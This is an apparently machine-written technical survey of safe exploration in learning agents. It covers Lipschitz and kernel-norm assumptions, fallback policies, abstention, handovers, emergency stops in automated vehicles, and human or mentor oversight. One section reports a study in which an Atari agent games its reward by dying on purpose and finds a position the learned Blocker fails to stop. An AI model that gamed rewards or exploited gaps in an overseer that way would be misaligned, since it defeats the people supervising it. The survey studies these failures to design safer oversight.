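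*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) supplied the proof. Its algorithm sorts the norms of 1,000 random functions, discards the most extreme, and uses a value near the top as its estimate. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for only two. With a true norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe choices when given a norm of 1 and missed the best setting when given 25. The new algorithm found the best setting safely and tuned a real pendulum over 30 trials without a failure.

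The guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's because the norm is now uncertain. With the settings in these experiments, the theorem gives a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent, that every trial is safe, and this bound holds with 99 per cent confidence.

It also depends on the norms of the true function and the random functions coming from the same distribution. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has access to nature's distribution, so the random functions amount to a prior belief about the true one. Their 200 test functions were sums of the same kind of building block as the random functions, so the test barely challenged this assumption. If none of the random functions includes a cliff, the algorithm may not allow for one, however many safe measurements it collects.

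Two papers from 2026 change what the user has to assume. Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm from how quickly the computed lower limit levels off as the measurements become denser. Their method needs exact and safe measurements throughout the range. Engineers may have these for a controller they can evaluate on a computer, but an agent still learning what is unsafe does not.

In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues drop the constant and build their intervals directly from random functions. The user chooses the building blocks, which can include sudden jumps, so the method can allow for a cliff if the user anticipated one. The researchers describe the choice of distribution as a modelling assumption on which the guarantee depends.

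These methods replace a guessed number with a guessed family of functions. This is an improvement because a user can look at the random functions and judge whether they are plausible, and because the estimate responds to the data, although the data still come only from the safe side of the boundary.

### What can justify a constant

Menn and colleagues say that users typically can't prove such assumptions and must be able to judge whether they are realistic. L is easier to judge than the norm because it describes a familiar idea, how much an outcome can change for a given change in the settings. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge case by case whether it is realistic.

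Sometimes L follows from geometry. A robot that moves one metre can't get more than one metre closer to a fixed wall, so L is exactly 1 for the distance to the wall. The robot on the island could rely on its distance to the water for the same reason.

Physical laws give similar limits. A 1,000-watt heater can't warm ten litres of water by more than about 1.4 degrees a minute, whatever the controller does. This limit comes from the conservation of energy and the properties of water, so nobody has to overheat the tank to find it. It assumes that the heater is the only source of heat and that the tank is full.

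If engineers can't get a number from geometry or physics, they can use a copy of the machine or a simulator to make the unsafe measurements that the agent can't. For example, they might tilt a spare rover on a rig until it topples and record how quickly its stability falls. In a simulator, they can try dangerous settings and use the steepest change they find, provided that they have checked the simulator against the real machine.

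The tests must include the boundary between safe and unsafe settings, because behaviour that is smooth among safe settings may change abruptly there. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues describe a system whose distance from its resting point is multiplied by a number a at every step. With a = 0.9999 the system settles, and with a = 1.0001 it moves ever further from that point. After 100,000 steps, the distance has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 in the first case and grown by about the same factor in the second.

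If the safety margin depends on this final distance, a valid L must exceed 100 million. An engineer who estimated L from stable settings alone would get a far lower figure, and the agent could easily move to an unstable setting. With a valid L and a margin of 1, the agent could change a by less than one hundred-millionth at a time.

### Dangers missing from the description

To use any of these constants, we must assume that safety depends on something in the agent's description of its situation. Suppose a rover describes each place only by its slope. It has learned on dry ground that 15-degree slopes are safe, and then it reaches one covered in ice. The two places have the same description, so the distance d between them is zero. The rover subtracts L·d from the margin it measured on dry ground, but L·d is zero however large L is, so the rover concludes that the icy slope is as safe as the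 dry one.

A more cautious L can't prevent this mistake. LoSBO's limit E could, if the designers treated ice as a measurement error and knew how much it could reduce the margin. If ice can reduce the margin on the robot's line by up to 2, then with E = 2 the robot would never go beyond position 1, although dry ground is safe as far as 3.

The car has the same weakness. Its two constraints depend only on the steering settings, so a setting that kept it on the track in one kind of weather counts as safe in every other. If designers add the temperature or the state of the road to the description, a valid L may exist again. But they will do so only if they already suspect that ice or rain is dangerous, and the agent's safe trials on dry ground give them no reason to suspect this.

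## Falling back on a conservative default

An agent that cannot tell whether an unfamiliar slope is safe may not need to find out if it has a safe fallback policy. It can follow the fallback most of the time and occasionally try something new, decline to act in unfamiliar cases, or start on a new course and return to the cautious one before it is too late. Each approach requires the agent to recognize when it is uncertain, so a rover that represents icy and dry slopes the same way has no reason to use its fallback on the ice.

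### Rationing an unknown policy

Suppose a delivery robot has a safe policy that costs 2 per run on average, because it sometimes brushes against furniture. Its harm budget is an expected cost of 5 per run, and no run can cost more than 100. The designers want to try a new policy about which they know nothing. Before each run, the robot picks one of the two policies at random and keeps to it until the run ends. If it picks the new one with probability p, it is sure to stay within the budget only if

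$$100\,p + 2\,(1-p)\;\le\;5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\;\le\;\frac{3}{98}\approx 3.1\%.$$

Over 1,000 runs, the robot can use the new policy about 31 times. Even if each of those runs costs the full 100, the average cost over all 1,000 runs is about 5.

The budget limits only the average cost. On average, the robot first tries the new policy in its 33rd run, and that run is as dangerous as it would be without a budget. If a cost of 100 means that the robot knocks someone down the stairs, the budget makes this accident rarer but no less serious.

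At a budget of zero, the safe policy must have zero cost and the condition becomes 100p ≤ 0, so p must be zero. Even a worst-case cost of 1 instead of 100 would force p to zero. The robot can never try the new policy unless somebody can show beforehand that it has zero cost. If the safe policy uses up the whole budget, p must also be zero. Theorists therefore require a strictly safe policy, one whose cost is below the budget. The difference, which is 3 here, leaves room to experiment.

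The robot can use the new policy more often as it learns more about it. How often it can do so depends on the highest cost the new policy could still have, given the data so far.

| Highest cost the new policy could have | Largest share of runs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1% |
| 50 | 6.3% |
| 20 | 16.7% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 5 or less | 100% |

The algorithms in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2026, follow this rule. Before each run, the agent works out the highest cost that its new policy could have in any world that fits its data, and sets the probability accordingly. The researchers prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs has zero constraint violation. But the policy in this theorem includes the random choice at the start of the run, and the constraint limits its expected cost, so a single run can cost 100 without counting as a violation. The theorem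 also covers limits on the cost of a single step, but these limits also apply to an average.

The agent has to know a strictly safe policy and its cost. If the robot's safe policy has a cost of 3 rather than the assumed 2, the mixture above can have a cost of up to 5.97 per run, which is over the budget. When the cost is unknown, the agent first runs the safe policy alone until it has estimated that cost well enough. With a million runs of 100 steps each and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this phase can last up to about 162,000 runs under the theorem. If the agent knows only that some strictly safe policy exists, it has to search for one, and the guarantee is then a fixed limit on total violation rather than zero violation.

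Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, had already proved a zero-violation result of this kind for agents with a single objective. Their agent estimates costs pessimistically and rewards optimistically. It runs only the safe policy until its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between the true cost and the budget, which would be 3.5 for the robot. By then, policies that differ slightly from the safe one also have pessimistic cost estimates within the budget, and the agent picks the one with the highest estimated reward. Liu and colleagues use mixing only in the proof, where they compare this agent with one that mixes the best policy with the safe one, giving the best policy the largest share the budget allows.

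Over a large number K of runs, each with H steps, they show that

$$\text{Regret}_K=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{|S|^3|A|\,K}\right).$$

Here d is the budget, c₀ is the safe policy's cost, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Õ hides constant and logarithmic factors. Halving the gap between d and c₀ doubles the regret bound. At a budget of zero there is no gap, so the theorem does not apply.

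Liu and colleagues also have an algorithm for an agent that knows no safe policy. The agent breaks the constraint in its early runs, but its total violation stays below a fixed limit however long it continues. In calculating that total, they let runs below the budget offset runs above it, whereas the 2026 researchers add up only the violations.

Another line of work, on conservative bandits, limits lost reward instead of harm. The agent's total reward must always be at least a fixed percentage of what a baseline policy would have earned. Suppose the baseline earns 1 per round and the agent has to keep 90 per cent of that. After nine rounds of the baseline, it can try one experiment that earns nothing. If an experiment could lose 1,000, the agent would first need about 10,000 rounds of the baseline. This makes sense for a shop that is testing prices, because good days make up for bad ones,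 but it does not work for a catastrophe that no amount of reward can make up for.

### Declining to act

If there were no limit on how much an experiment could lose, no number of baseline rounds would be guaranteed to offset the loss. Liaw and Plaut note that earlier work on fallbacks generally assumes a limit on the damage one step can do and a known gap between the budget and the fallback's cost. Their own work makes neither assumption.

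The agent already has a policy that works well in familiar cases and unpredictably in others. In each round it sees a case, described by n numbers, and either follows the policy (commits) or abstains. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The most familiar case is the origin, where all n numbers are zero and committing earns a positive reward. Cases farther from the origin are less familiar. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, so an enormous loss is possible only very far from the origin.

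Their first theorem is about an agent that commits in the first round whatever it sees. Suppose L is 1 and the reward for committing is 1 minus the distance. Half of all cases lie at distance 2, a quarter at distance 4, an eighth at distance 8, and so on. The agent then loses 1 half of the time, 3 a quarter of the time and 7 an eighth of the time, and it could have avoided these losses by abstaining. Its average loss is the average distance minus 1. Each possible distance adds 1 to the average distance (2 × ½, 4 × ¼, 8 × ⅛), and there are infinitely many distances, so the expected regret of this single decision is infinite.

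Liaw and Plaut prove this for every distribution of cases whose average distance is infinite. A similar proof covers an agent that commits with some fixed probability, or that abstains for a fixed number of rounds and then commits regardless. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once, so the theorem rules them out in such settings. But the infinity comes from extremely rare cases. In the example, half the time, the careless agent loses only 1 in the first round. The theorem does not apply when the average distance is finite.

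An agent can also be too far from familiar cases for caution to help. In the second theorem, every case lies at distance T from them, where T is the number of rounds, and a coin toss decides between two worlds. Committing always earns 1 in the first world, but in the second it earns 1 − LT at that distance, which is a heavy loss when T is large. The agent can't tell which world it is in until it commits.

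- If the agent never commits, it misses a total reward of T in the good world. Its average regret over the two worlds is T/2.
- If it commits even once, there is a one in two chance that it is in the bad world and loses at least LT − 1. Its average regret is at least (LT − 1)/2.

With L = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, these come to 5,000 and about 500. Whatever the agent does, its regret averaged over the worlds is at least about 500, so it must have at least that much regret in one of them. With ten times as many rounds, both figures are about ten times as large, so the regret per round never shrinks towards zero. This is the Heaven-or-Hell problem with the option to wait, except that the size of the harm depends on how unfamiliar the cases are.

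Liaw and Plaut's algorithm handles the situations in between by drawing a trusted region around the origin with a radius of ln T, which is 9.2 for 10,000 rounds and 13.8 for a million. Outside the region, the agent always abstains. Inside, it divides the space into small cubes and averages the rewards it gets in each. It keeps committing in a cube until the average is so low that committing there must do more harm than good, even allowing for noise and variation within the cube. From then on, it abstains in that cube.

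The agent is therefore cautious outside the region but bold inside it, where it treats an untested cube as worth trying and will take some losses. With L = 1 and a million rounds, one commitment can lose at most about 14, while the whole run could earn up to a million. Liaw and Plaut regard mistakes of this size as bad but not catastrophic.

They prove a limit on the expected regret. Divided by the number of rounds, it is

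$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}_T]}{T}\;\le\;C\left(\frac{(L+\sigma^2)\,(\ln T)^{n+1}}{T^{1/(n+2)}}+\bar\nu(\ln T)\right),$$

where C is a constant, σ measures the noise in the rewards and ν̄(R) is the probability that a case lies at distance R or more.

The first term accounts for the loss from learning inside the region. For n = 1, with L + σ² and C both set to 1, it is about 1.9 per round after a million rounds and 0.43 after a billion. An agent that always abstains never loses more than 1 per round, so with these values the guarantee is useful only in very long runs. The guarantee gets weaker as the description of a case gets longer, because the term is divided by the cube root of T for n = 1 but only by the twelfth root for n = 10. Liaw and Plaut say the bound is most meaningful when n is small.

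The second term is the loss from abstaining. If a case lies beyond distance R with probability 1/R, the agent abstains on about 7 per cent of cases over a million rounds. Halving that share would take a trillion rounds.

Unlike SafeOpt, this agent does not move outward when cases near the edge turn out well, though Liaw and Plaut suggest this as an improvement. The radius depends only on the length of the run, so an agent that will run for longer accepts larger single losses. This makes sense if a catastrophe is a loss too big to earn back in the time available. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that, in their model, any error stops being catastrophic if the run is long enough, which is not true of a death. The guarantee also requires the agent to know L and the noise level, and the cases to come independently from one unchanging distribution.

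### Handing over in mid-course

Abstaining suits an agent that deals with separate cases, such as a program that approves or refuses loans. A car halfway round a bend cannot abstain, so it needs a cautious policy that can take over from where it is. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, built an algorithm called SOOPER around such handovers. The agent starts with a cautious policy, trained on old data or in a simulator, and learns a more rewarding one. At each step it takes the action a_t that the new policy proposes only if

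$$c_{<t}+\gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t)\;<\;d .$$

Here c_{<t} is the cost of the run so far and d is the budget. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and then following the cautious policy to the end. If the sum is not below d, the cautious policy chooses the action instead.

Suppose the budget is 25, a robot has already incurred a cost of 10, and discounting is negligible. For a wide gap between two obstacles, Q is 8 and the sum is 18, so the robot may go through. For a narrower gap, Q is 17 and the sum is 27, so the cautious policy takes over. The second estimate is high partly because the robot adds a penalty wherever its model of its own movements is uncertain. The penalty shrinks as the robot collects data, and once Q for the narrow gap has fallen to 12, the robot may try it.

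The agent only has to check that the cautious policy can still finish the run within the budget after the next action, whereas the agent in ACTSAFE had to prove that its new policy was safe from start to finish.

The agent improves the new policy by practicing in its learned model. Each practice run stops where the rule would hand control to the cautious policy, and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can safely earn more without them. A bonus for visiting uncertain states leads it to gather data that will widen its choices.

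Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and the average regret per episode falls towards zero. They assume known Lipschitz constants for the movements, the reward and the cost, and a known limit on the norm of the function that describes the movements. Engineers have trouble supplying these constants. They also assume that the agent can start afresh after each episode.

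The assumption about the cautious policy is demanding too. The policy must satisfy the constraint in every world the agent initially considers possible, and in every state its expected cost must be no higher than that of the best policy that satisfies the constraint. The second condition is hard to meet because an exploring agent will reach states that the cautious policy would never have entered. A driver who has never gone faster than 50 kilometres an hour may be safe at that speed and still be unable to regain control of a car doing 120.

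In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues used a group of neural networks as the model and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They trained a cautious policy for each of five simulated tasks and then changed the physics, as happens when a robot leaves the simulator. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning in all five tasks. It also earned at least about as much reward as any competing method that did so, although all the methods started from the same cautious policy. It also met the constraint in two further tests, one where the agent saw a cart and pole only through small grey images and one where the cautious policy came from two million recorded steps. Unless they stated otherwise, the researchers estimated costs by averaging over 128 runs, so the results don't show that every run stayed within the budget.

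They also trained a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car made 60 decisions a second, with delays in its controls and position measurements. The cautious policy came from a physics-based simulator. In five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice as much reward as the cautious policy, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning. This is good evidence that handovers work on a fast-moving machine. However, a budget was reasonable here because a model car that clips a tyre does little harm, and it would not be reasonable for a full-sized car among pedestrians.

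### When stopping is not safe

Some theories avoid the problem of rescuing an agent by giving it an emergency stop that always works. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) presents MASE, an algorithm that allows only actions whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. If no action qualifies, the agent uses the stop, which returns it to its safe starting state from any state with probability 1. The agent then receives a penalty for the action that led to the stop, and the penalty is larger when the agent was more certain of the costs.

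With this stop and a valid measure of uncertainty, the agent stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ. But it uses the stop in exactly the states where a real machine may be unable to avoid harm. In MASE, the speeding car one metre from the brick wall could use the stop to return to the start of its journey. Wendl and colleagues object that such an action can effectively "stop time".

In a simulator, a reset does work this way and takes no effort. Wachi and colleagues think the assumption is also natural where a person can step in. They acknowledge that help is expensive in hazardous places, where the agent would have to learn its own way back, and leave this to future work. An agent that learns its way back by trial and error again faces the problem of learning what is unsafe without first experiencing harm.

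The rules for automated cars also rely on stopping. A car that can no longer drive itself has to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which should bring it to a halt in a "minimal risk condition". Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that this condition is only the least risky one available at the time and may not be safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane can still be hit by other cars. A driver who comes up behind it at 130 kilometres an hour, takes a second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 118 metres to stop. In fog, the driver may not see the car until it is much closer than that.

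According to Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, this approach assumes that less movement means less risk, and that everyone else on the road can adapt to a stationary car. They collected public reports of cases where this went wrong:

- In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of one neighbourhood and blocked them.
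- In Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over in severe weather, as their designers intended, and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp.
- In Austin in 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road near a shooting that killed three people. It blocked an ambulance until emergency workers moved it.

Stopping may well prevent crashes far more often than it causes harm, but a collection of failures cannot show how often it does so. The cases do show that a default may be safe only by the measure its designers chose. The delay to the ambulance harmed neither the car nor its passengers. If the designers count only collisions, they will treat the harm from stopping as zero, and every calculation based on that figure will be wrong. A default may also be safe for one car but unsafe when ten cars use it at once.

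A better default requires more knowledge. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre counts as minimal-risk only if it takes the car's surroundings into account. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated 1,880 emergencies at a T-junction. Cars that could steer out of the way avoided a collision in 81 per cent of cases, and their average remaining impact speed was 9.0 kilometres an hour, compared with 18.9 for emergency braking alone. But to steer out of the way, a car has to know where the free space is and how it handles at the limit of its grip.

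The agent also needs a way to leave its default. Under EU rules, a fully automated car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the problem that triggered it is gone. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 possible triggers, from flash ice to a failed power supply, and find little in the regulations about how the operator should get the car moving again. In Switzerland, if the system cannot move the car, only a driver at the scene may move it.

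### What the agent learns from playing safe

A good default protects an agent without teaching it what it is avoiding. Unlike abstaining, running a cautious policy produces data, but mostly about the situations that policy leads to. A car that always drives at 30 kilometres an hour learns a lot about braking at 30 but almost nothing about braking at 100 on a wet road.

Liu and colleagues' agent does learn from following its safe policy, because policies that differ only slightly from it mostly lead to the same states. To learn about policies that differ more, the agent still has to try them, and the gap between the budget and the safe policy's cost limits how much harm it can risk in doing so. The delivery robot learns about its new policy only from the 3 per cent of runs in which it uses that policy. With a budget of zero, it would learn nothing about the new policy, even after a million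 safe runs.

Frequent use of a default can also slow learning that would have been safe. In two simulated navigation tasks, MASE stayed within its cost limit in every episode, while three standard methods repeatedly exceeded it. But its final policy earned less reward than theirs, which Wachi and colleagues attribute partly to the emergency stops. The agent's estimates of danger were sometimes too cautious, so it ended runs that could safely have continued and didn't learn what would have happened next. An agent that could ask a mentor instead of stopping might have learned this.

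## Asking a human supervisor

A person who knows that a slope is too steep can warn the rover before it starts to climb, so the rover learns about the danger without tipping over. In this case, claim (2), that an agent can learn about an action only by taking it, is false. The agent's safety then depends on what the person knows and how quickly they can pass it on.

### Blocking harmful actions

*Trial without Error* (2017) tested the most direct arrangement, in which a human checks every action an agent proposes before the agent takes it. As the agents learned to play three Atari games, a human overseer either allowed each action or replaced it with a safe one. The agent received a penalty for every blocked action. Two of the researchers acted as overseers, and they slowed the games down so that they could keep up.

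After 4.5 hours the researchers stopped and used their own decisions to train a "Blocker", a neural network that predicts from the screen and the proposed action whether the human would have stepped in. They set it to block too much rather than too little. The Blocker then took over, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. Since Atari games contain no real catastrophes, the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe.

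| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | With no oversight | With the human, then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | More than 10,000 (5 per 1,000 frames) | 1 per 10,000 frames |

The agents still learned to play well. Other agents, which were heavily penalized for each catastrophe but not blocked, never stopped causing them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of making the forbidden move kept swinging between one in a billion and three in ten. The Blocker did not forget because its training was over. In Pong it also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one previously rewarded for entering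 the forbidden zone.

In Road Runner, the player is a bird chased by a coyote. An agent can raise its score by dying at exactly the right moment, because it then repeats the easy first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker did not stop this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training images, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

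The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting their mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had labelled and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 2 per 1,000 frames to 1 per 10,000. Over ten million frames, that is still about 1,000 deaths. An agent that gets more reward by getting past the Blocker will tend to find its remaining errors through random exploration.

The human's time is the other difficulty. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

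$$C = t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where t_human is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophic actions the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations for each such example. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. But the agent in Pong was a beginner that kept trying the forbidden move. Once it had learned to avoid it, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

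A more careful agent needs its overseer to watch for longer. *Trial without Error* estimates at least a year of watching for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent might need 100 million frames just to reach all the ledges it could fall from. A shorter version of the paper calls constant human oversight "prohibitively expensive" for the algorithms of the time. The researchers suggested, among other things, letting the person rest until the agent gets close to danger or to somewhere new. The agent would then need a rule for calling the person back that never misses a new kind of catastrophe.

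### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell study such rules in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round, the agent sees a situation x, described by n numbers, and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and that action is carried out. Let μ(x, a) be the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, provided that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving the whole run is then the product of the chances in all T rounds. Regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and the agent's:

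$$\text{Regret}_T=\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu\big(x_t,\pi_m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu(x_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here π_m is the mentor's policy, so π_m(x) is what the mentor does in situation x.

Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per round shrink, which is too weak when a mistake can be catastrophic. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per round has a low average loss, but its chance of surviving 100,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total regret to approach zero as runs get longer. They also require the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero, since otherwise the agent could leave every decision to the mentor.

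The agent never observes μ, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how probable it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To use an answer in a situation that is not exactly the same, it needs an assumption that the researchers call local generalization:

$$\big|\,\mu\big(x,\pi_m(x)\big)-\mu\big(x,\pi_m(x')\big)\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The first term is the chance of surviving x by doing what the mentor would do there. The second is the chance of surviving x by doing what the mentor does in another situation, x′. The closer the two situations are, the less the agent risks by copying the mentor's action from x′.

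A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrates this with X-rays. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one is useful for the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, the assumption might fail, and the designers would need to describe the spots in a way that placed these two far apart.

L plays the same role here as the Lipschitz constant in SafeOpt, but the agent does not need to know its value. It only needs to measure how far a situation is from those it has asked about. A larger L still means that the agent needs a longer run before the guarantee becomes useful.

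### Why an agent may have to keep asking

Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that for any agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds, there are problems where the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches 1 as the run gets longer. This holds even if the agent knows L and sees every situation in advance.

In the proof, a situation is a number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The proof divides this range into many small sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other is slightly risky. A separate coin toss for each section decides which, so the supervisor's answer in one section gives no information about any other. The risk is greatest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without breaking the assumption.

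Suppose there are a million rounds, 30,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent never asks about at least 29,000 of the sections, and there it can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time. A wrong guess has, on average, a 1 in 120,000 chance of being fatal. But the agent makes about 480,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of surviving them all is about 2 per cent, while the mentor is certain to survive.

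The mentor in this proof switches between the two actions as often as there are sections, with no pattern the agent could learn. An agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a simple enough pattern.

### When to ask

The positive theorem requires the agent to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. The class must also be learnable in one of two senses that theorists use for problems where mistakes are not dangerous.

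Suppose a mentor on Earth tells the rover to climb every slope below some cut-off steepness and go round the rest, and the class contains one such rule for each possible cut-off. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class allows every combination of answers. Here it is 1, because a single slope can get either answer, but no cut-off would have the rover climb the steeper of two slopes and go round the gentler one.

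The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing each situation based on the learner's past guesses. It is infinite for cut-offs, because the opponent can always pick a slope in the middle of the range still in doubt.

The theorem needs either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and situations that do not come from such an opponent. In the second case, no set of situations may be more than 1/σ times as probable as it would be if all situations were equally likely. Natural terrain is much more likely to meet this condition than an opponent who looks for the learner's blind spots. Plaut, Zhu and Russell then prove that

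$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}_T]=O\!\left(\frac{d\,L}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T\right),$$

where d is the dimension of the class. For a long enough run, the agent is almost as likely to survive as the mentor, and it asks in an ever smaller share of rounds. In their summary, a class that an agent can learn without catastrophic risk is also learnable with it, as long as the agent can ask for help.

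The agent's rule has two parts:

1. It keeps a weight for each policy in the class and draws one at random according to the weights. That policy proposes an action. Now and then the agent asks the mentor at random and lowers the weights of the policies that disagreed with the answer.
2. Before acting, it looks for the most similar situation in which it asked because it was unsure and the mentor chose the proposed action. If that situation is farther away than a set threshold, it asks.

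Suppose the mentor's cut-off is 20 degrees, the threshold is 2 degrees, and the rover can safely wait for an answer. So far the rover has asked about a 10-degree slope, which the mentor told it to climb, and a 25-degree slope, which the mentor told it to go round. It then meets five more slopes.

| Slope | Proposed action | Closest slope where the mentor chose it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
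| 11° | Climb | 10° | The rover climbs |
| 14° | Climb | 10° | It asks, and the mentor says climb |
| 24° | Climb | 14° | It asks, and the mentor says go round |
| 19° | Climb | 14° | It asks, and the mentor says climb |
| 20.5° | Climb | 19° | It climbs, though the mentor would have gone round |

When the rover reaches a 24-degree slope, it has already asked about a slope that differs by only one degree. The mentor went round that slope, so it is no evidence that climbing is safe. A rule that required only a similar earlier slope would have let the rover climb.

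At 20.5 degrees the rover makes a mistake. Because the slope is only 1.5 degrees from one that the mentor climbed, local generalization limits the extra risk to 1.5 × L. If L is 0.001 per degree, the extra risk is at most 0.15 per cent. The first part of the rule limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits the extra risk from each. The designers choose a smaller threshold for a longer run, so that the total extra risk from mistakes shrinks towards zero.

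### Worlds that cannot be reset

In this model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell ended their paper by asking whether an agent could also earn high reward in a world that its actions change permanently and that is never reset. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* shows that it can, even when the number of possible states is infinite. Earlier guarantees of this kind required a finite number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about every one.

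The 2025 paper compares the agent and the mentor when each acts separately from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is nearly as large as possible.

Plaut and colleagues start with any standard algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's choices when it receives the right answer in every round. They first show that the algorithm still works if it asks the mentor in only a random fraction of rounds. Adding the distance rule then makes it avoid catastrophe. Finally, they prove that an agent of this kind also gets nearly as much reward as its mentor, without any change to the algorithm.

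The last step works by counting as a catastrophe any choice that sends the agent somewhere the mentor would not have gone. Suppose the total chance of this over a million rounds is 1 per cent, and each round's reward is between 0 and 1. The agent's expected loss is then at most about 10,000, or 1 per cent of the maximum possible reward. As runs get longer, that chance falls towards zero, and so does the average loss per round.

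The guarantee weakens quickly as the description of a state gets longer. With n numbers in the description, the number of questions grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The regret grows at the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor. Setting all constants to 1 gives the following numbers of questions.

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Share of a million rounds in which the agent asks | Rounds needed before the share falls to 10% |
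|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 thousand |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

The real figures could be much worse, because one of the constants is the spread of the states raised to the power n. The agent has to ask about every part of the space it passes through, and the number of parts multiplies with each dimension added to the state. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect an agent that started with a set of recorded examples to need far fewer questions.

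### Assuming the worst about anything new

An agent can also decide when to ask without measuring distances. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers a very large collection of possible worlds and updates the probability of each as it learns. Its designers choose a level of pessimism β, such as 95 per cent. At each step the agent takes the most probable worlds until their combined probability reaches β, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those worlds.

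Such an agent has little reason to explore, so the mentor explores for it. At each step the agent draws one possible world and one guess about the mentor's policy from its beliefs. It lets the mentor act if following that policy in that world would earn more than the agent's own worst case by a large enough margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero whatever it does. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

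Their safety theorem is about any event E that has never happened, such as a reactor overheating. With enough pessimism, the agent will probably never be the one to cause it first. For every such event, the agent's collection contains a twin of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As in the Heaven-or-Hell problem, no observation can separate the twins before E happens. The twin therefore never becomes less probable relative to the true world. If β is high enough to include it, the agent expects nothing from causing E and does something else or hands over to the mentor. The probability that this holds for the agent's whole life is at least

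$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}.$$

Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true world, and c_E is how probable the twin is compared with the true world.

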